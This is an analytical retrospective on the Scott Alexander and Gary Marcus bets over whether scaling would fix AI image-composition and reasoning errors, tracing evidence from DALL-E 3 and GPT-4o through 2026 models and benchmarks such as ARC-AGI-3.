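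Most forecasters still expected Alexander to win soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, but no model won it for him in 2023. Edwin Chen of Surge AI reported the next test in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024). DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten but the farmer in only two, mainly because most of the basketballs looked orange. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth. It came close on the fox prompt. In one image the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held the fox but people saw a tongue or a cherry instead of lipstick. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed.

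In December 2024 a user ran the prompts through Imagen 3, generating at most four images for each, and counted every scene except the raven as correct. Alexander counted only three as correct, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Either score would have won Alexander the bet, but he could not reach Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

On 1 June 2025 a reader used GPT-4o to generate the images that settled the bet. All five scenes were right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander gave the model's release date as May 2025, but *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows that OpenAI released the image generator on 25 March.

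The first-try successes are much stronger evidence than the bet required. A model that drew such scenes correctly half the time would get five in a row right only about 3% of the time. DALL-E 3 had needed ten attempts to produce two acceptable farmers.

### Marcus's reply

Alexander opened his victory post by describing the bet as one that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus answered the next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. Five prompts are a small sample, and these had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them or on close variants. Marcus wrote that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he "thought it was a stupid bet" for that reason.

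He then asked GPT-4o to draw a new scene with five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

Marcus was right that the bet did not establish mastery, though its terms did not require it. His suggestion about training data is a less convincing explanation of the win. The prompts had been public for a year and a half when DALL-E 3 failed the llama and the raven in all twenty attempts, so publication alone had not been enough for a model to succeed. Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee, and he called it "markedly better than DALL-E 2". A reader of Astral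 Codex Ten changed the details of two examples Marcus had used in 2022 and got good pictures of both, including one of a horse riding a cowboy. Memorising five prompts would not explain these results, although OpenAI may have trained on many scenes of this kind.

The five-character scene also tests something different from most of the bet's prompts. Those prompts put ordinary things in unusual relations, while three of Marcus's characters and the doctor's bicycle have the wrong number of parts. To draw a three-headed bear, a model has to depart from nearly every bear in its training data. Marcus counts both kinds of task as compositionality, which he defines roughly as understanding or constructing wholes in terms of their parts, but success with unusual relations is not evidence of success with unusual numbers of parts.

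Alexander's post also showed GPT-4o failing a harder prompt for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper in its hands and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. Readers noticed that the shoulder under the raven was not properly attached to the fox. Alexander compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He still thought that people and AI differed in degree rather than in kind, in line with his 2022 theory that understanding is deep pattern-matching. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) gives the comparison some support. It found that DALL-E 3 improved on DALL-E 2 but remained weak in scenes with many objects and relations. But a model with no real grasp of relations might also do worse as their number grows, so this result doesn't show which man was right.

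The most useful evidence came from Davis, who had been testing strange objects rather than crowded scenes. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) repeated 17 prompts that he had given ChatGPT in November 2024. Each time, ChatGPT had three chances, and Davis explained what was wrong after each failure. In November it failed 11 of the prompts. In July 2025 GPT-4o failed four of those 11, along with one new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals showing. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. In December 2024, Marcus and Davis had put the November failures at 13, and Davis doesn't explain the difference on his later page.

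GPT-4o still failed four of the old prompts, but only one of those failures was a plain mix-up of parts. It gave the aeroplane eagle's wings but kept the ordinary wings as well. Davis's final complaints about the other three were that coffee would leak out of a cup full of holes, that a bicycle chain was wrong, and that a second pedal was missing. These errors are real, but they have more to do with how cups and bicycles work than with interpreting the prompt. The rerun counts against the idea that GPT-4o had learned only the bet's prompts, but it also shows that Marcus could still find failures easily.

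Marcus offered Alexander another bet. He had found half a dozen clear counterexamples in under an hour, evident "even to a teenager". He predicted that finding more would be just as easy at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs".

### Whether size won the bet

The bet's terms did not mention size, so a model of any design could have won. But Alexander had announced the bet in an essay titled "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs," and Surge AI summarized his argument as a prediction that "bigger (but not fundamentally different) models" would largely fix the errors.

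That description does not fit OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which presents GPT-4o's image generation as a new approach, built into the model that handles language. DALL-E works by diffusion, whereas GPT-4o is autoregressive: it generates an image in sequence, each part depending on what came before, much as a language model generates text. OpenAI calls this a "fundamental difference". Diffusion may still produce the final pixels, because a sample picture in OpenAI's launch post shows a whiteboard diagram in which a transformer feeds a diffusion model. Even so, the prompt no longer has to be compressed into a CLIP embedding, the step where DALL-E 2 probably lost track of which object had which property.

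OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on images and text together, then applied what it calls "aggressive post-training". The company says the model has a "tighter binding" of objects to their traits and relations, and can handle 10 to 20 objects, while other systems struggle with about five to eight. GPT-4o replaced DALL-E as ChatGPT's default image generator between Davis's two runs, so the improvement he measured probably reflects that change.

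Size may well have helped too. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's number of parameters, so outsiders can't separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training. Alexander's earlier guess about a better language model has held up well. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), Imagen had a simpler design than DALL-E 2 but used a very large language model to process the prompt, and GPT-4o's image generator is part of a language model. Scaling had done much to improve those language models. But connecting one to an image generator in a new way is a change of design, and the bet gives little evidence that a larger DALL-E 2 would have been enough to win it.

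The result also counts against the commenters who told Alexander that accurate pictures would need an entirely new paradigm. GPT-4o is a transformer, one of the established network designs that Marcus included in his shorthand for existing methods, and OpenAI mentions no explicit symbols or rules in its account.

### Newer models in 2026

Alexander had suggested that a model might draw his fox correctly if it could plan the picture, draw part of it and check the prompt before going on. He thought such skills might emerge from scaling or that engineers might add them by hand. OpenAI took a step in that direction with ChatGPT Images 2.0, whose thinking mode adds reasoning and tool use to image generation, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) of 21 April. OpenAI would not tell reporters what kind of model Images 2.0 was, TechCrunch reported in *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly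 good at generating text* (2026). Its successor, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), came out in September with more consistent editing and more accurate infographics.

Marcus's best-known test of an image generator is to request a picture of a horse riding an astronaut. Google's Imagen 4 still failed four times out of four when Marcus tested it in June 2025 for *Image generation* (2025). In April 2026, a user asked Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who rides a pelican that rides a bicycle. Willison (2026) posted the result, which has all four in the right order, though the astronaut has strangely long, gripping toes. This is only one picture, and users are more likely to share successes than failures.

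Simpler requests could still fail. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* (2026), Keleher asked for a spider missing its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. When he tried to correct it, he got a spider with five legs and a piece of another leg floating nearby. Someone more skilled at prompting later got the right spider after a few attempts. This raises the old question of whether a successful rewording should count.

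In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus tested a new ChatGPT image engine on bicycles. A labelled diagram he had seen online called the large rear gear a brake, and the tandem he requested had a rear handlebar shaped like a saddle. He conceded that the average person couldn't have completed the task either. Some of these mistakes would be obvious to a teenager, but others take some knowledge of bicycles to spot, so not all of them are the kind of counterexample he promised for 2027.

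Nobody appears to have published a test of Marcus's five-character scene on Images 2.0 or 2.5. His prediction still held in the spring of 2026, when Keleher found an error with one simple request. If it holds to the end of 2027, it will show that image generators remain unreliable, but not that the cause is a limitation inherent in language models. OpenAI has disclosed too little about how the newer systems work for outsiders to tell whether an error comes from the language model or the part that draws.

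## Language models from 2023 to 2026, and how much of the gain came from size

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day, provided that it had the same architecture as GPT-3, only with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected GPT-4 to make errors. Nobody could have settled the bet anyway, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, architecture or training data. Marcus complained about this that month in Communications of the ACM.

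GPT-4 made errors, as both men had expected. Marcus soon pointed to questions about the position of words and letters that it got wrong. A user who tried a similar question asked for the third word of a sentence and got "third" instead of "the". Some readers blamed tokenization. GPT models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, so their input doesn't directly show how words are spelled. That explains miscounted letters well, but miscounted words less well, since spaces separate words.

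### The 15 prompts again

In the same month, a reader of Alexander's blog gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", after telling it to answer in 50 words or less. GPT-4 got every one right. The 2022 model had scored nine and a half by Alexander's stricter count.

The obvious objection was data contamination. Marcus had just warned against testing GPT on well-known examples verbatim because they were almost certainly in the training data. One person replied that he had reworded a couple of the prompts and GPT-4 had done just as well. Another argued that the published articles contained GPT's wrong completions, so a model trained on them would not obviously learn the right ones. But Marcus and Davis had printed the intended ending of at least one story, and Alexander's essay had printed many correct completions. The reworded prompts are better evidence against contamination,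 but success on a couple of them can't rule it out for the others.

A perfect score on 15 questions also doesn't rule out a fair number of errors on similar questions, because a model that failed one in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. Reworded versions of Davis and Marcus's 80 prompts would have made a better test.

Marcus thought GPT-4 was better than its predecessors only in degree, and he denied that it was a "massive win" for the scaling hypothesis. But he also complained in the same article that nobody knew how big the model was. Without knowing its size, he could not say that scaling had disappointed, and Alexander's supporters could not credit size with the 15 right answers.

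### Simple errors and a famous proof

Early in 2025, Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4o, for a table of every US state with its population, area and median income. The table left out several states. A critic with paid access to o1, another OpenAI model, made the same request and got all 50. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, which gives the model a chance to check its work. OpenAI has not published either model's size, but the difference in training is a plausible explanation for the better table.

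Users were still reporting simple errors in August 2026. The AI Downside's *‘It Invented the Feathers’* (2026) collects a week of complaints from the forum Hacker News. One model misidentified a bird and made up feathers to support its answer. Others miscounted letters, invented sources or ignored the written rules of a programming project. The collection doesn't show how often models make errors, and it probably leaves out successes because the site documents the downsides of AI.

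The main complaints about models' errors have changed since the lists of 2020, which included where somebody left their clothes and how to get a table through a door. Marcus's emphasis has changed too. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), his first example of something that people can usually do and machines still struggle with was to "not make stuff up". He may think that invented facts and bad physical reasoning have the same cause, a missing world model. But in 2022 he argued that the kinds of error stayed the same while particular examples got fixed, and that claim now looks weaker.

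Marcus's argument hasn't failed entirely. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes a Tufts University study of models that control robots. The models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings between pegs, but failed as the researchers added rings. People who master the puzzle have a method that still works with more rings.

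Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Few people in 2022 would have expected a system to solve problems of this kind while people were still complaining about miscounted letters.

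Automatic checking is one reason the proof and the invented feather can coexist. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so a model can make many mistakes along the way and still end with a correct proof. No similar check catches an invented feather. Automatic checking also helps with training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and right answers are easiest to reward when a computer can recognise them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, suspected that recent models do best in "verifiable domains", and the contrast between the proof and the bird fits that suspicion well. The proof is still hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems cannot reason, but it is little evidence of how often they go wrong when nothing checks them.

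### What improved the models besides size

Instruction tuning had already changed GPT-3's answers without making it larger. Companies have since trained models to reason at length, given them tools such as the ability to run code, and made training more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching a given level of ability takes a sixth as much computation each year as it did the year before. If that rate had held from June 2022 to December 2026, better algorithms would have been equivalent to about a 3,000-fold increase in computation.

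Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest in solving abstract visual puzzles, gives an extreme example. Networks with 7 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3, achieved competitive results without first being trained on general data. A good method can evidently replace a great deal of size on one narrow kind of task. But these networks can't write a sentence, so they don't show that size is unnecessary for general ability.

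Size and algorithms are also hard to separate. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to test new methods. More efficient methods make each further increase in scale more valuable. Even so, if algorithms contributed most of the recent gains, "AI Size Solves Flubs" is at best an incomplete explanation of why the errors became rarer.

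That does not make Marcus's explanation right. He has long recommended hybrids that use neural networks to recognise patterns and classical AI techniques to help with planning and reasoning. Instruction tuning and reasoning training instead adjust the parameters of a neural network. Tools come closer to his proposal, because a program that a model writes and runs is symbolic in the ordinary sense.

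Marcus restated his position in 2025 in a way that fits this history better. In July, he told a reader that his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". Later that year, in *How to Rethink A.I.* in The New York Times, he wrote that "it now seems I was right", because more data had helped language models only to a degree. The restated claim is safer than his 2022 estimate of an 80% chance that AI would need symbol manipulation. The success of models like o1 neither refutes nor confirms it, because OpenAI did more than scale them, and their success doesn't show what the same money would have achieved through scaling alone.

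Alexander's position has also changed. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue whenever an older approach stopped turning scale into results efficiently. He thinks language models still turn scale into results. If they stop, he expects the leading companies to try ideas they already have and, after a few months of confusion, carry on from the same point.

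He also argues that even a large invention might not take long. He estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something tends to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting at least *x* more years for an invention of similar importance is 9/(9 + *x*). That gives a 25% chance of one within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For something as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Each estimate is based on a single past wait, so they are useful mainly against people who are sure that a new paradigm is decades away.

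Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, applies the same rule to AI progress as a whole. He grants that every exponential trend eventually flattens but denies that critics can tell when. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to a graph of AI capabilities, which he counts as the worst of three famous cases of predicting the end of a trend too early. He admits that understanding what drives the trend would be better, and he offers Lindy's Law for when nobody understands it.

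This is a reasonable defence of expecting more progress. But it would work equally well if size had contributed very little, so it doesn't support what he wrote about size in 2022.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its results on ARC-AGI-3 bear on the argument about world models more directly than anything else since 2022. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of only 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

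Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. OpenAI's features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. With those features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

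Many reports compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW had made the same mistake. It explained that Sol had used the standard harness, so its 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

In the corrected figures, Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differ by about 37 points, and none of that gap is due to size, because the model is the same. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes another large gain without a larger model. The 55-point gap between Sol and Astra in the standard harness does come from the model. Size may account for some of it, but Marcus was disappointed on the day of the release that outsiders knew so little about how Astra works.

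Astra's notes interested him most. Astra recorded the games in a compact notation that it made up as it played. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to mechanisms that it had numbered by colour. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened.

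Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built and used them. But he also called his reaction "VERY tentative" and said the key question was how robust the ability would turn out to be.

The same notes fit at least as well with Alexander's theory that a network can develop a world model without anyone designing one. ARC Prize describes the notation as Astra's own and doesn't mention OpenAI adding any symbolic component. As far as outsiders know, a neural network wrote the symbols and did the planning, whereas in Marcus's hybrids classical techniques help with the planning. Astra therefore supports Marcus's view that explicit models of the world are useful for reasoning, but it is evidence against the view that engineers have to build them in.

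Astra's notes don't fully support Alexander's prediction either. He expected world models to appear as networks got bigger, but OpenAI may have trained Astra specifically to keep such notes.

The notation may also matter less than Marcus hoped. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only its notes, so short, exact notes are especially useful. Astra scored far higher in the other harness, which preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra used a symbolic model of the game when it scored 99.9%.

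### Alexander's five predictions in December 2026

| | Prediction, in brief | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A significantly better language model before 2030 | Met |
| 2 | A model with few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030 | Open; depends on what counts as few |
| 3 | AGI descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | Open until most people agree that AGI exists |
| 4 | AGI arrives without a shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | Open; also depends on what counts as neurosymbolic |
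| 5 | AGI arrives without any further paradigm shift | Open; also depends on whether reasoning training was one |

The first prediction required an admission from Marcus himself. In 2023 he wrote that GPT-4 was "clearly better" than GPT-3. In 2026 he wrote that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance.

The second is harder to judge. Alexander gave outperforming a ten-year-old as an example of success, and a model that answers all 15 of the old prompts would probably do that on similar questions. "Few or no embarrassing errors" is a stricter standard, and inventing a feather is a fairly embarrassing error.

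Alexander's prediction market on the play-money site Manifold covers nearly the same question, whether Marcus will still be able to draw egregious errors from language models in 2028. It resolves yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer but a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. Bizarre tricks don't count, such as using the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some GPT models behave strangely. Requiring repeated failure improves on the 2020 lists, which included prompts that GPT-3 had passed in another run.

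The price was 43% in October 2025, so traders thought it slightly more likely than not that Marcus would fail. Even then, they disagreed about how the market would resolve. One noted that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus scored 58% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, and another doubted that OpenAI's o3 still failed any of Marcus's recent examples. They also argued over whether miscounted letters should count, and whether an average teenager could solve a Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, which takes 255 moves. In March 2026, traders in a much smaller market, Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, put the chance that pure language models will still make stupid errors at 50%, but both prices predate Astra.

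The other three predictions can't be judged without an AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about how people may look back on the moment, since OpenAI had not announced that Astra passed any test of AGI. He settled on the term "proto-AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It does not claim that Astra qualifies, because the games in its ARC-AGI-3 test have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is more open-ended. Marcus agreed that success on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that Astra is an AGI. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. He said this in September, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which may bear on one of those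 tasks, making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

If most people came to accept Astra as AGI, the third prediction would very probably come true, since Astra belongs to the GPT line. The fourth would depend on who added the symbols. Alexander's wording requires people to add them deliberately, so a notation that Astra developed itself would not count against him, but a code interpreter that OpenAI supplied might support Marcus's position.

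On the fifth, Alexander's 2026 list of landmark discoveries makes his position harder to defend because it includes long reasoning, which he dates to 2024. If long reasoning was a paradigm shift, an AGI built on it would make his prediction false, unless he had allowed for that much change.
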